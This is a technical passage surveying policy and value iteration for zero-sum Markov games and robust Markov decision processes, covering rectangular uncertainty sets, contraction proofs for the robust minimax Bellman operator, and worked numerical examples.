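State 2 is worth −1.25 and state 3 is worth 1.25, so the minimiser should play b₂. But at a starting estimate of zero the two actions tie. If the algorithm breaks the tie towards b₁, the Newton direction is (0.04, −1.25, 1.25). The sum of squared residuals is 1 at the start, and a step of length α along this direction changes it to about

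1 + 0.12α + 1.13α²

which is more than 1 for every positive α. The search goes on shortening the step forever, and the estimate never moves.

The proof does not account for points where the sum of squares has no derivative. Zero is such a point, because the minimiser's best action changes there. The slope formula is correct only if b₁ remains optimal after the step, in which case the sum would fall at a rate of 2. But any step in this direction makes state 2 better than state 3 for the minimiser, so b₂ becomes optimal and the sum rises. The original algorithm, which has no line search, would have taken the full step, switched to b₂ and finished in the next round. The line search, added to prevent cycling, therefore stops the algorithm from solving a problem with only one decision-maker, which ordinary policy iteration always solves.

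Badger and colleagues suggest that the search may fail even if it does not start exactly on a kink. It may be possible to alter the game so that the search takes smaller and smaller steps towards a kink without ever crossing it, though they do not construct such a case. They do show that the search can get stuck even from the starting point prescribed by the 1991 theorem, as happens in a variant with γ = 0.8.

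### Repairs that keep the fast step

Badger and colleagues instead propose Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration (RCPI), which tests the Newton step by the largest residual over states, ‖T₀v − v‖. Each round of value iteration reduces this residual to at most γ times its previous value, and RCPI requires at least as large a reduction. The user sets a limit m on the number of correction steps. If the matrix games are solved exactly, a round that starts from v proceeds as follows.

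1. Solve the matrix games for v to obtain greedy policies for both players.
2. Compute what this pair earns, u, from the linear system.
3. If γᵐ⁻¹ times the residual of u is larger than the residual of v, discard u and use T₀v as the next estimate.
4. Otherwise apply T₀ to u until its residual is at most γ times that of v, which takes at most m applications, and use the result.
5. Stop when 2γ/(1 − γ) times the residual is at most the permitted error ε. By the bound for greedy policies, neither player can then gain more than ε by deviating.

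Because the residual falls by the factor γ in every round, RCPI cannot cycle. In Van der Wal's game with γ = 0.75 and m = 0, RCPI accepts the step from 0 to 12, since the residual falls from 3 to 2. It rejects the step from 12 to 4, which would leave the residual at 2, and moves to 10 by value iteration instead. From there it reaches 8 within two rounds.

In the worst case, RCPI with m = 0 needs no more rounds than value iteration, although each round also involves solving a linear system. It also requires solving the matrix games to within an error about 700 times smaller than ε at γ = 0.9, and about 79,000 times smaller at γ = 0.99.

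Badger and colleagues timed the algorithms on random Markov games with 200 to 1,000 states and on three kinds of robust one-agent problem, in which Nature replaces the minimiser. The discount factors were 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The table gives median times in seconds, for RCPI without a limit on corrections.

| Large problems | RCPI | Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
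| Markov games | 2.3 | 2.3 | 253.0 |
| Inventory management | 84.8 | 87.2 | 23,629.6 |
| Gambler's ruin | 54.3 | 54.3 | 106.6 |
| Gridworld | 23.7 | 23.6 | 145.2 |

The safeguard adds almost no computation in typical cases, and it matters in the inventory problems, where Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's algorithm sometimes cycled. RCPI's speedup over value iteration ranges from a factor of about 280 in inventory management to 2 in gambler's ruin. In gambler's ruin the only reward comes at the maximum capital, and its effect on the estimated values spreads back one state per improvement step, so evaluating the other states exactly is wasted effort. The paper's abstract claims a speedup of "several orders of magnitude" over other convergent algorithms, but that describes the comparison with value iteration. Hoffman and Karp's algorithm ran only on the small problems, where its median time for Markov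 games was 0.5 seconds, compared with 0.3 for RCPI.

Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Zero-Sum Markov Games*, instead look further ahead before fixing the policies. Their algorithm combines value iteration steps with evaluation steps in proportions that guarantee convergence. The bound that gave γ < 1/3 shows why lookahead helps. If H − 1 rounds of value iteration come before each greedy choice and full evaluation, the error is multiplied by at most 2γᴴ/(1 − γ), which is below one for large enough H. This crude bound requires H = 29 at γ = 0.9 and H = 528 at γ = 0.99, so the guarantee requires the most lookahead when value iteration is slow.

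Bertsekas's method does not use policy improvement. It splits each step into a turn for the minimiser and a turn for the maximiser, with a separate value function for each, and rescales them so that both turns discount the future. Convergence then follows from a contraction that holds for all policies at once, and the proof does not need monotonicity. Different processors can update different states without waiting for one another.

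### What a constant discount factor buys

All these guarantees concern approximate solutions. For some problems, policy iteration also finds the exact solution, in a number of arithmetic operations that depends only on the numbers of states and actions, not on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if it has a polynomial bound of this kind and its intermediate numbers do not grow too long. According to *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026), Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that such an algorithm exists for one-agent problems with a constant discount factor, and Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick extended the result to stochastic games in 2013.

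The 2013 theorem covers turn-based games, in which only one player moves in each state. Both players in such games have deterministic optimal policies, and there are finitely many deterministic policies. No such theorem can hold for games with simultaneous moves, because their value may be irrational, as in Renault's game.

Asadi and colleagues study one agent facing Nature, with a separate uncertainty set for each state and action. With n states and m actions, their version of policy iteration needs at most a constant times

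nm × log(1 − γ)/log γ

rounds, for any closed and bounded sets of distributions. The last factor is about 22 at γ = 0.9, 458 at 0.99 and 6,904 at 0.999, so the bound is useful only if γ stays away from one. As in Hoffman and Karp's algorithm, each round must also find the opponent's best reply to a fixed policy, and here the shape of the uncertainty set matters.

Suppose that the set contains every distribution within a given Lₚ distance of the nominal one. For p = 1 the distance is the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance, and for p = ∞ it is the largest absolute difference. Asadi and colleagues find Nature's best reply in strongly polynomial time in both cases. For whole numbers p ≥ 2, they prove that deciding whether the value reaches a given threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of p-th roots of whole numbers reaches a given threshold.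 The square-root version of that problem has been open since 1976, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for it. Roots enter through Nature's best reply. When p = 2, for example, the most that Nature can take away is the radius times a square root of summed squares, as long as no probability reaches zero.

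## 1973 to 2013: planning for one agent with uncertain transition probabilities

According to Grand-Clément, Satia and Lave published the first paper on the problem of one agent against Nature in 1973, twenty years after Shapley's games, and noted the problem's resemblance to Shapley's model. In 2005 Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that a Bellman recursion solves the problem when the uncertainty at each state-action pair is independent of the uncertainty at the others. In 2013 Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended the theory to uncertainty that links the actions available in a state, and proved that the problem is computationally hard when the links are unrestricted.

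### Nature's moves are transition models

In a robust Markov decision process, a single agent faces Nature. If R(π, P) is the expected discounted reward of policy π under model P, the agent looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of [ min over P of R(π, P) ]

In this formulation, Nature moves only once, before play starts, by choosing a complete transition model from a set that is usually infinite. The agent, however, can adapt to what has happened during play.

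The set is (s,a)-rectangular if each state-action pair has its own set of distributions and Nature may choose from each of these sets independently. It is s-rectangular if Nature may choose independently across states, but its choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is therefore also s-rectangular. The corresponding condition for two players gives each triple (s, a, b) its own set. *Sample-Efficient Tabular Self-Play for Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) assumes this condition, and the uncertain running system satisfies it.

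To see the difference in the running system, suppose that the minimiser always plays A and B equally often. Only one decision-maker is left, and both of its actions keep the system running with probability 0.7. Nature can lower these probabilities under one of two rules:

- It may take up to 0.1 from each action, which is an (s,a)-rectangular set. The staying probability is then 0.6 whatever the agent does, and running is worth 1/(1 − 0.54) ≈ 2.17.
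- It may take up to 0.1 in total from the two actions, which is an s-rectangular set. An agent who always plays A still gets 2.17, because Nature takes everything from A. An agent who mixes equally loses only 0.05 on average and gets 1/(1 − 0.585) ≈ 2.41.

So an agent may need to randomise against an s-rectangular set. Against an (s,a)-rectangular set some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal, a result that *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with $s$-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits to the two papers of 2005. The Bellman operator for such a set is

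(Tv)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ min Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

where the minimum runs over the distributions that Nature may choose for s and a. For an s-rectangular set, each state instead requires the solution of a small zero-sum game, in which the agent chooses a mixed action and Nature chooses distributions for all the actions together. Value iteration converges in both cases, by an argument that also covers two players.

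### One parameter in two states

The recursion can go wrong when Nature's choice in one state restricts its choice in another. Take a machine that earns 1 per step in its good state and 0 in its bad state. At every step it switches state with probability λ, which is the same in both states. Nobody knows λ, which may be anything from 0 to 1. The agent has no decisions to make, so the only question is how low the return can be. At γ = 0.9, a machine that starts in the good state is worth

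5 + 1/(0.2 + 3.6λ)

This is lowest at λ = 1, where the machine alternates between the two states and earns 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26.

The Bellman recursion gives a different answer because it uses the worst λ for each state separately. It uses λ = 1 in the good state, which sends the machine to the bad state, and λ = 0 in the bad state, which keeps the machine there. Its fixed point gives the good state a value of 1, but no permitted model has that value because λ must be the same in both states.

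The worst λ also depends on where the machine starts. From the bad state, λ = 0 gives a return of zero. If the machine is equally likely to start in either state, every λ gives an expected return of 5, while the recursion gives 0.5. This set has no single model that is worst from every starting state, whereas a closed and bounded rectangular set always has one.

According to Grand-Clément, the Bellman operator exists and is a contraction for any closed and bounded set, but when the set is non-rectangular, the operator's fixed point is the value for a larger set, which contains every combination of the choices available in the separate states. Nature has more options in the larger set, so the fixed point can be too low but never too high. Grand-Clément also proves a converse, that if a closed, bounded and convex set is not s-rectangular, the recursion gives the wrong value for some rewards,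 starting distribution and discount factor. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the difficulty less exactly, as the absence of a contractive Bellman operator for non-rectangular sets.

### How hard the general problem is

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm for it is known. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with $s$-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* attributes this result to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, who also showed that every optimal policy may have to randomise and use the history of play.

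Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that starts from a routing problem. The problem is to decide whether the one-way roads between n towns allow a tour that visits every town once and returns to the start. In the robust version, each town is a state, and Nature chooses the probability of taking each road. The agent has no decisions and earns 1 on every visit to the starting town, so Nature tries to make these visits rare. Nature must choose probabilities that add up to one over the roads into each town, as well as over the roads out of it.

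Under this rule, the average time between visits to the starting town is at most n steps. Variation in that time can only help the agent, because an early return gains more from discounting than an equally late one loses. The agent therefore receives at least

1 + γⁿ + γ²ⁿ + … = 1/(1 − γⁿ)

and receives exactly this much only if every return takes exactly n steps, which is possible only if a tour exists. Whoever could compute the worst case could therefore tell whether there is a tour. The difficulty comes from the rule about incoming roads, since it ties together Nature's choices in different towns.

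The set in this proof is convex, so convexity alone doesn't make the problem easy. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating the worst case is NP-hard for general sets. But *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that an agent can compute an optimal robust policy in polynomial time if the set is convex and rectangular.

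### Fixed models and changing models

Real transition probabilities may drift, which can be represented by letting Nature choose a new model at every step. If the policy is stationary and the uncertainty set is rectangular, this Nature can do no more harm than one that must keep the same model throughout, even though it has more options.

Hold the policy fixed, and let w(s) be its worst-case value according to the Bellman recursion. At each step, whatever model Nature uses and however it arrived at its choice,

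expected value of [ rₜ + γw(sₜ₊₁) ] ≥ w(sₜ)

because w(sₜ) is the minimum over everything that Nature may do in that state. Adding up these inequalities with weights γᵗ, as in the proof for Shapley's games, shows that the policy earns at least w(s₀) against any changing Nature. Now let Nature commit itself, in each state, to a choice that attains the minimum. Rectangularity guarantees that these choices together form a permitted model, and against that model the policy earns exactly w(s₀). So the best that a changing Nature can do is already available to a fixed one.

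The switching machine shows where the argument needs rectangularity. Nature can hold the return to 1 by setting λ = 1 for one step and λ = 0 from then on, but it cannot get the return below 5.26 if it must keep λ fixed.

If a policy can learn from experience, it can matter whether Nature has to fix its choice or can change it at every visit. In an example from Grand-Clément, the agent chooses one of two actions in a home state. One action leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and both states lead back home. Nature decides which action leads to the good state. At γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy chooses each action with probability 1/2 and earns 2.37. If Nature has to fix its choice, the agent can try one action at random, see where it leads, and choose correctly from then on, which earns 4.29. If Nature can change its choice at every visit, the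 agent learns nothing useful from earlier visits and again earns 2.37.

This gap depends on the set containing only two models. If Nature may also fix any mixture of the two, it can make each action lead to the good state half of the time, so no policy earns more than 2.37. Grand-Clément proves more generally that for a closed, bounded, convex and s-rectangular set, some stationary policy is optimal even among policies that use the whole history.

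The timing of Nature's choice can matter too. When Nature could lower the staying probabilities of the running system's two actions by a total of 0.1, the agent gained by mixing because Nature had to divide the reduction between the actions before seeing which one was chosen. If Nature sees the action first, it applies the whole reduction to that action, and the value falls from 2.41 to 2.17. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the order makes no difference because Nature's choice for one action doesn't restrict its choice for the other.

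### Computing the worst case at one step

When the set is (s,a)-rectangular, each application of T requires computing, for every state and action, the lowest possible average of v over the next state. The difficulty of this depends on the shape of the set.

For a total variation ball of radius ρ around a nominal distribution P₀, Nature moves probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one, until it has moved ρ in total. For example, three next states with values 10, 6 and 1 and nominal probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 have a nominal average of 2 + 3 + 0.3 = 5.3. If ρ = 0.3, Nature moves all 0.2 from the first state and 0.1 from the second to the third. The probabilities become 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and the average falls to 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0.

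The same number comes from a dual problem with a single unknown, a cap c between the lowest and highest values of v:

worst average = max over c of [ Σ P₀(s′) min(v(s′), c) − ρ(c − min v) ]

To see why, replace every value above c by c. This can't raise the average under any distribution. The capped values differ by at most c − min v, so moving ρ of probability lowers their average by at most ρ(c − min v). Each c therefore gives a lower bound on the worst average. As c rises, the bound goes up as long as states worth more than c have a total nominal probability above ρ, and then it goes down. At the turning point it is exact. The turning point is always at one of the values of v, so three candidates are enough here:

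| Cap c | Nominal average after capping | Deduction ρ(c − 1) | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Contamination sets are simpler still. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, take the idea from robust statistics. With probability 1 − R the next state follows the nominal distribution, and with probability R Nature chooses it. Nature always chooses the worst state, so the worst average is

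(1 − R) Σ P₀(s′) v(s′) + R min v

which with R = 0.3 is 0.7 × 5.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.01. (Wang and Zou work with costs, so in their formula Nature picks the maximum.) They point out that the contamination set lies inside the total variation ball of radius R, but then call the ball the less conservative of the two. The reverse is true. The ball is the larger set, so its worst case is at least as bad, here 3.0 against 4.01. In the running system, contamination with R = 0.1 allows Nature to lower the staying probability of matching actions from 0.9 to 0.81, but not to 0.8.

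A Kullback–Leibler ball contains the distributions P for which Σ P(s′) log(P(s′)/P₀(s′)) is at most ρ. To find its worst average, charge Nature a price β per unit of divergence. For a given price, Nature does best by multiplying each nominal probability by e^(−v(s′)/β) and rescaling the results to add up to one, so that probability shifts smoothly towards the low-value states. Substituting this distribution again leaves a problem with one unknown:

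worst average = max over β > 0 of [ −β log Σ P₀(s′) e^(−v(s′)/β) − βρ ]

Pinsker's inequality, which Wang and Zou quote, bounds total variation distance by the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A divergence ball of radius 0.18 therefore fits inside the total variation ball of radius 0.3. In the three-state example, the best β is about 5.1.

| Set | Nature's distribution | Worst average |
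|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 5.30 |
| Contamination, R = 0.3 | 0.14, 0.35, 0.51 | 4.01 |
| Kullback–Leibler, radius 0.18 | 0.066, 0.361, 0.573 | 3.40 |
| Total variation, radius 0.3 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3.00 |

The sets also differ on outcomes that the nominal model rules out. A Kullback–Leibler ball contains only models that rescale the nominal probabilities, so a probability of zero stays at zero. If a failure never happens in the simulator, it never happens in any model in the ball around it. The other two sets do contain models in which it happens, provided that Nature may give any state positive probability.

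### What rectangularity costs

The main objection to rectangular sets is that they make the agent too pessimistic. If one physical cause, such as a worn part, raises the failure rate in some states and lowers it in others, a rectangular set still allows the worst rate in every state at once. For the switching machine, the guarantee drops from 5.26 to 1. The agent may then give up reward to guard against combinations that cannot occur.

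Building the sets from data adds to the pessimism. Grand-Clément notes that if a set built from data contains the true model with a probability of 95 per cent, the policy's guarantee holds with at least that probability. But with 100 pairs of states and actions, each with its own confidence set, the simplest way to get 95 per cent for all of them together is to allow each set an error probability of only 0.05 per cent, which makes every set wider. The worst case can then put all 100 estimates at their limits at once, although independent errors would hardly ever do this.

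One argument for rectangular sets is that enlarging a set to make it rectangular can only lower the computed value, so a guarantee for the larger set also holds for the smaller one. The larger set may even be the right one. Grand-Clément shows that if the transition probabilities change over time and can respond to the current state, a stationary policy has the same worst case over any closed and bounded set as over its rectangular enlargement. The objection that rectangular sets are too pessimistic therefore applies only when the unknown probabilities stay fixed over time. Rectangular sets also make computation easier, since the exact alternative is NP-hard in general.

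Some uncertainty sets keep links between states and still allow a recursion. In an r-rectangular set, every transition distribution is a weighted average, with known weights, of r unknown distributions called factors, which different states and actions share. Nature chooses each factor separately. If rewards don't depend on the next state, the worst choice for each factor is the one that gives the lowest average of v. This choice is the same in every state, so one model is worst everywhere and the recursion is correct. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses shared factors in some states and s-rectangular uncertainty in the others.

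The condition on rewards is essential, as another two-state example from Grand-Clément shows. From either state, the next state is the first state with unknown probability λ, and the reward is 1 whenever the state stays the same. The model has only one factor, but Nature prefers λ = 0 in the first state and λ = 1 in the second. The recursion lets Nature choose λ separately in each state, so it gives a value of zero. With a fixed λ and γ = 0.9, the value from the first state is at least 4.99.

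## From 2011: the robust minimax operator in zero-sum games

From 2011 onwards, researchers added the uncertain transition probabilities of single-agent robust decision processes to Shapley's games, which had assumed that the probabilities were known. In the simplest kind of robust game, the probabilities are chosen from the uncertainty set to favor the opponent, and value iteration converges for every discount factor below one, however large the set is.

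### Nature sides with the minimiser

Let π be the maximiser's policy and ν the minimiser's. In the shared worst case, the pair has a single payoff:

J(π, ν) = the lowest expected discounted reward under π and ν over all models in the uncertainty set

The minimiser and Nature both try to lower J, so uncertainty hurts only the maximiser. Zhou and Wei describe the maximiser as a controller that must withstand both a strategic opponent and model errors. If each player instead judged policies by its own worst model, the two payoffs would generally not sum to zero, and the recursion below would not apply.

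Suppose that the uncertainty set is rectangular, with a separate set U(s, a, b) for each state and pair of actions. The robust minimax Bellman operator T is then

(Tv)(s) = val [ r(s, a, b) + γ inf Σ P(s′) v(s′) ]

where the infimum runs over the distributions P in U(s, a, b). The infimum is the greatest lower bound, which equals the minimum whenever a minimum exists. To apply T, find the worst average of v for each pair of actions, by the same methods as for one agent, enter the results in a matrix, and solve the matrix game.

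Zhou and Wei's operator acts on tables instead of value functions. It starts from a table f that gives a payoff f(s, a, b) for every triple, solves the matrix game in each possible next state, takes the worst average of those values, and adds the reward. The two versions alternate the same steps and differ only in where they start. Zhou and Wei's games last a fixed number of steps, H, without discounting. Since nothing follows the last step, H backward applications give the exact value, and no convergence argument is needed. The games here have no last step, so convergence comes from the discount factor.

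### Why the operator is a gamma-contraction

We assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that 0 ≤ γ < 1, and that each U(s, a, b) is a non-empty set of probability distributions. The proof again uses Blackwell's two conditions, with one extra step for Nature.

To show that T is monotone, suppose that u ≤ v in every state.

1. For every P in U(s, a, b), the average of u is at most the average of v, because probabilities are never negative.
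2. The worst average of u is therefore at most the average of v under every P in the set. That makes it a lower bound on all these averages, so it cannot exceed the greatest lower bound, which is the worst average of v.
3. Since γ is not negative, each matrix entry for u is at most the matching entry for v. Raising the entries of a zero-sum matrix game cannot lower its value, so Tu ≤ Tv.

Now add a constant c to v in every state. Probabilities add up to one, so the average of v rises by exactly c under every P, and the worst average rises by c too. Each matrix entry rises by γc, and so does the value of the matrix game:

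T(v + c) = Tv + γc

T is a contraction by the same argument as in the known game. With d = ‖u − v‖, the two properties give Tu ≤ T(v + d) = Tv + γd. Exchanging u and v gives the reverse bound, so ‖Tu − Tv‖ ≤ γ‖u − v‖. Tv is finite because rewards are bounded, as they always are in a finite game. Since γ < 1, T has exactly one fixed point, and value iteration converges to it from any starting point.

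Nature may choose quite different models for u and v, but the worst-case averages still differ by no more than the largest difference between u and v in any state. Suppose there are two possible next states and Nature may choose any distribution over them. The value functions (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ by 1 in each state, and Nature picks opposite states for them, yet the worst average is 0 in both cases.

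### The size and shape of the set

The proof does not depend on the size of U(s, a, b), the shape of its boundary or the distance used to define it. The set need not be convex or closed, and it may consist of just two models.

For contamination sets, Wang and Zou carry out the calculation line by line. The worst-case average is 1 − R times the nominal average plus R times the lowest value. If two value functions differ by at most d, the nominal part changes by at most (1 − R)d and Nature's part by at most Rd. These add up to d, so the bound does not depend on R. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves contraction for a variant in which Nature may choose only among neighbouring states. The theorem covers every γ between 0 and 1 and every R from 0 to 1, including R = 1, where the nominal model has no influence.

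Rewards may be uncertain as well. In *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Nature chooses the reward together with the transition probabilities, and the one-agent operators are still gamma-contractions. Uncertain rewards do not complicate the proof because rewards do not multiply v. However, the paper requires every transition vector in the set to be a probability distribution.

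A carelessly constructed uncertainty set can break that requirement. Suppose the players of the running system always match, and someone models the staying probability as 0.9 ± 0.2 without capping it at 1. The set then contains a staying probability of 1.1 and a failure probability of −0.1, and negative weights again destroy the gamma-contraction. The error goes unnoticed as long as the running state is worth more than the failed state, because Nature then chooses 0.7.

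A robust operator can remain a contraction even when the worst case is only approximated. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) consider one agent and a Kullback–Leibler ball. Finding the worst average there means finding the best penalty β per unit of divergence, and they train a neural network to predict 1/β. For any fixed β, the formula given earlier for such a ball is monotone in v and rises by c when v rises by c, so the resulting operator is again a gamma-contraction. Since the true worst average is the maximum of this formula over β, a wrong β can only make the result too low. The error is usually small because the formula is flat near its maximum. In the earlier example, with three next states worth 10, 6 and 1, the best β was about 5.1 and gave 3.40, while a β of 4 gives 3.35. Kim and Sreenath bound the error in one application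 of the operator by a constant times the square of the error in 1/β. They say that the contraction holds whether the prediction is exact or approximate, but the argument requires β to stay fixed while v changes. If β varies arbitrarily with v, raising v might lower the output.

### Solving the uncertain running system

In the uncertain version of the running system, Nature may move up to 0.1 of probability between running and failed. Running is worth more than failed, which is worth 0, so Nature always moves probability towards failure:

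| | Minimiser plays A | Minimiser plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser plays A | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Maximiser plays B | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Both players still choose A and B equally often, and the value of this matrix falls from 0.7 to 0.6. Each round of value iteration therefore computes

new v(running) = 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 × v(running) = 1 + 0.54 v(running)

The fixed point is 1/(1 − 0.54) ≈ 2.17, compared with 2.70 when both players know the probabilities. In Zhou and Wei's version, the table at the fixed point contains 2.57 for matching actions and 1.78 for differing ones, and the value of that matrix game is also 2.17.

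As in the known game, the iterates that start from 0 are lower bounds, and those that start from 10, with the failed state set to 0, are upper bounds.

| Round | Starting from 0 | Starting from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 6.40 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 4.46 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 3.41 |
| 4 | 1.99 | 2.84 |

After four rounds, someone who did not know the answer could be certain that it lies between 1.99 and 2.84.

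Each round multiplies the error by 0.54 rather than 0.9, because failure again adds to the effect of discounting. From some other starting points in the same game, the error shrinks only as fast as the general bound guarantees. If both states start at 10, the failed state's estimate falls to 9, then 8.1, then 7.29, so its error is multiplied by exactly 0.9 each round.

The Bellman residual still bounds the error, because that argument relies only on the contraction. When the first change is 1, a general bound from Grand-Clément guarantees an error of at most 0.01 after 70 rounds, but the running system needs only 12.

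Changing the radius of the uncertainty set moves the fixed point but never removes it:

| Radius | Worst staying probability, match / differ | Value of running | Error multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 / 0.5 | 2.70 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.4 | 2.17 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 1.82 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 / 0 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

More uncertainty makes convergence faster in this game only because of its rewards. If the maximiser lost 1 per step while the system ran, instead of earning 1, Nature would keep the system running for as long as possible. At radius 0.1 the staying probabilities would then be 1.0 and 0.6, and the multiplier would be 0.72, up from 0.63 without uncertainty. No choice by Nature can raise it above 0.9.

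A longer step can speed up the iteration. *A Generalized Minimax Q-learning Algorithm for Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2019) replaces the operator for a known game by

T_w v = wTv + (1 − w)v

which has the same fixed point and, for w above 1, goes past Tv. Blackwell's conditions show how far it can go. Adding c to v now adds [1 − w(1 − γ)]c to the output, so a larger w gives a stronger contraction. The operator stays monotone as long as the total weight on the current state's own value is not negative, which means that w can be at most 1/(1 − γp), where p is the smallest probability of remaining in the same state. The argument carries over to the robust operator if p is the smallest such probability that Nature can choose. In the running system p is 0.4, so w can be 1.56. The guaranteed factor improves from 0.9 to 0.84, and the iterates from zero become 1.56, 2.00, 2.13 and 2.16.

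### From a fixed point to the value of the game

Papers often state together that T has exactly one fixed point, that this fixed point is the value of the dynamic game, and that the players' order of choice does not matter. Kim and Sreenath, for example, list a discount factor below one, bounded rewards, (s,a)-rectangularity and compact (closed and bounded), convex sets as standard conditions for contraction and for the convergence of value iteration. Those conditions are sufficient, but the contraction itself does not need rectangularity, compactness or convexity.

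| Conclusion | Conditions beyond γ < 1, bounded rewards and true probabilities |
|---|---|
| Value iteration converges to a unique fixed point | None |
| Nature can hold the maximiser to the fixed point with one permitted model | Rectangularity |
| Max-min equals min-max | A minimax theorem for the one-step games |

Let V be the fixed point, and let the maximiser play optimally in the matrix games built from V. Every permitted distribution gives at least the worst-case average, so the sum used for Shapley's games shows that the maximiser earns at least V(s₀). This holds even if the minimiser uses the whole history and Nature changes the model at every step.

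For the upper bound, suppose the minimiser plays optimally in the same matrix games and Nature chooses a distribution that attains the infimum for each triple (s, a, b). Rectangularity ensures that these choices together form a permitted model. The same sum with the inequality reversed shows that the maximiser earns at most V(s₀). If no distribution attains the infimum, Nature can still come within any positive ε of it, which changes the total by at most γε/(1 − γ). The robust value therefore exists and equals V. Both players have optimal stationary policies, and Nature has optimal or nearly optimal choices. Without rectangularity, the maximiser can still guarantee V, but Nature may be unable to hold the maximiser to V.

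A similar recursion gives the worst-case value of fixed policies. *Roping in Uncertainty* (2024) proves this for games with finitely many steps and s-rectangular uncertainty sets, where both rewards and transitions are uncertain. The proof works backwards from the last step and constructs a single game model that attains the worst case throughout.

Turning the robust game into an ordinary stochastic game also shows why the value exists. For one agent, Grand-Clément adds an intermediate state for each state-action pair, in which Nature moves alone. With an opponent, play can pass in the same way from s to an intermediate state (s, a, b), where Nature chooses the distribution of the next state. Each original step becomes two, each discounted by √γ, and the rewards need rescaling to match. The minimiser and Nature now count as one player. Nature needs only the finitely many corners of a total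 variation ball over finitely many states, so Shapley's theorem applies directly. A Kullback–Leibler ball has a curved boundary, so it requires a version of the theorem for infinite action sets.

The translation changes what the players know. In a stochastic game they see each other's past choices, but an agent in a robust decision process never sees which probabilities Nature chose. Grand-Clément shows that this difference does not matter for compact, (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty sets with discounting, because neither the agent nor Nature gains from remembering the past.

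### When the order of choice matters

Contraction holds for either order of the maximum and minimum. Suppose neither player of the uncertain running system may randomise. If the maximiser chooses first, the minimiser picks the other action, and the staying probability is 0.4. If the minimiser chooses first, the maximiser matches its action, and the probability is 0.8. Each order has its own Bellman operator. Both operators are monotone and both discount constants, so both are gamma-contractions, but their fixed points are 1.56 and 3.57 respectively. Value iteration with either operator converges to that operator's fixed point. Badger and colleagues use the same property for operators that fix one player's policy and let the other player optimise.

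This gap disappears when the players use mixed actions. For a fixed v, the worst average for each pair of actions is a number, so von Neumann's theorem applies and both orders give 2.17. The set U(s, a, b) does not have to be convex, because Nature's best choice for each pair does not depend on the players' probabilities.

With an s-rectangular uncertainty set, Nature chooses the model for all actions in a state together. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the one-agent case as a simultaneous-move game, because Nature commits before it sees the action. Such a game has a value if the set is convex and compact. The usual minimax theorems do not apply directly to the total return, which need not be concave in the policy or convex in the model. Grand-Clément therefore applies Sion's minimax theorem, a generalisation of von Neumann's, to one step at a time, where the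 payoff is linear in each side's choice. Monotonicity and contraction then extend the result to the whole game. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) represents these problems as stochastic games in which the second player picks corners of the uncertainty set and reaches the rest of the set by mixing them.

If the set of models is not convex, the value can depend on who commits first, even with one agent. In the earlier example, one action in the home state leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, and Nature chooses between two models. At γ = 0.9, the agent can guarantee 2.37 if it commits to a stationary policy first. If Nature commits first, the agent always picks the right action and earns 4.74. As Grand-Clément points out, a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, which is the set together with all mixtures of its members. Value iteration therefore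 computes 2.37 whether or not Nature may mix the two models, but 2.37 is the correct value for both orders only if Nature may mix them.

With two players, convexity is no longer enough. Suppose that matching actions keep the system running with probability 0.9. When the actions differ, the probability is also 0.9, except that Nature may take away up to 0.4 in total, divided as it likes between the two ways of differing. This set is convex, compact and s-rectangular. If Nature takes the share θ from one of them and the rest from the other, the staying probabilities are:

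| | Minimiser plays A | Minimiser plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser plays A | 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.4θ |
| Maximiser plays B | 0.9 − 0.4θ | 0.9 |

If the maximiser commits first, its best strategy is to mix equally. The minimiser can then play A while Nature sets θ = 1, which lowers the staying probability to 0.7. If the minimiser and Nature commit first, without coordinating, their best choice is an equal mixture and θ = 1/2. Either action then gives the maximiser a staying probability of 0.8. At γ = 0.9 the values are 2.70 when the maximiser commits first and 3.57 when the minimiser and Nature do, and again each is the unique fixed point of a γ-contraction.

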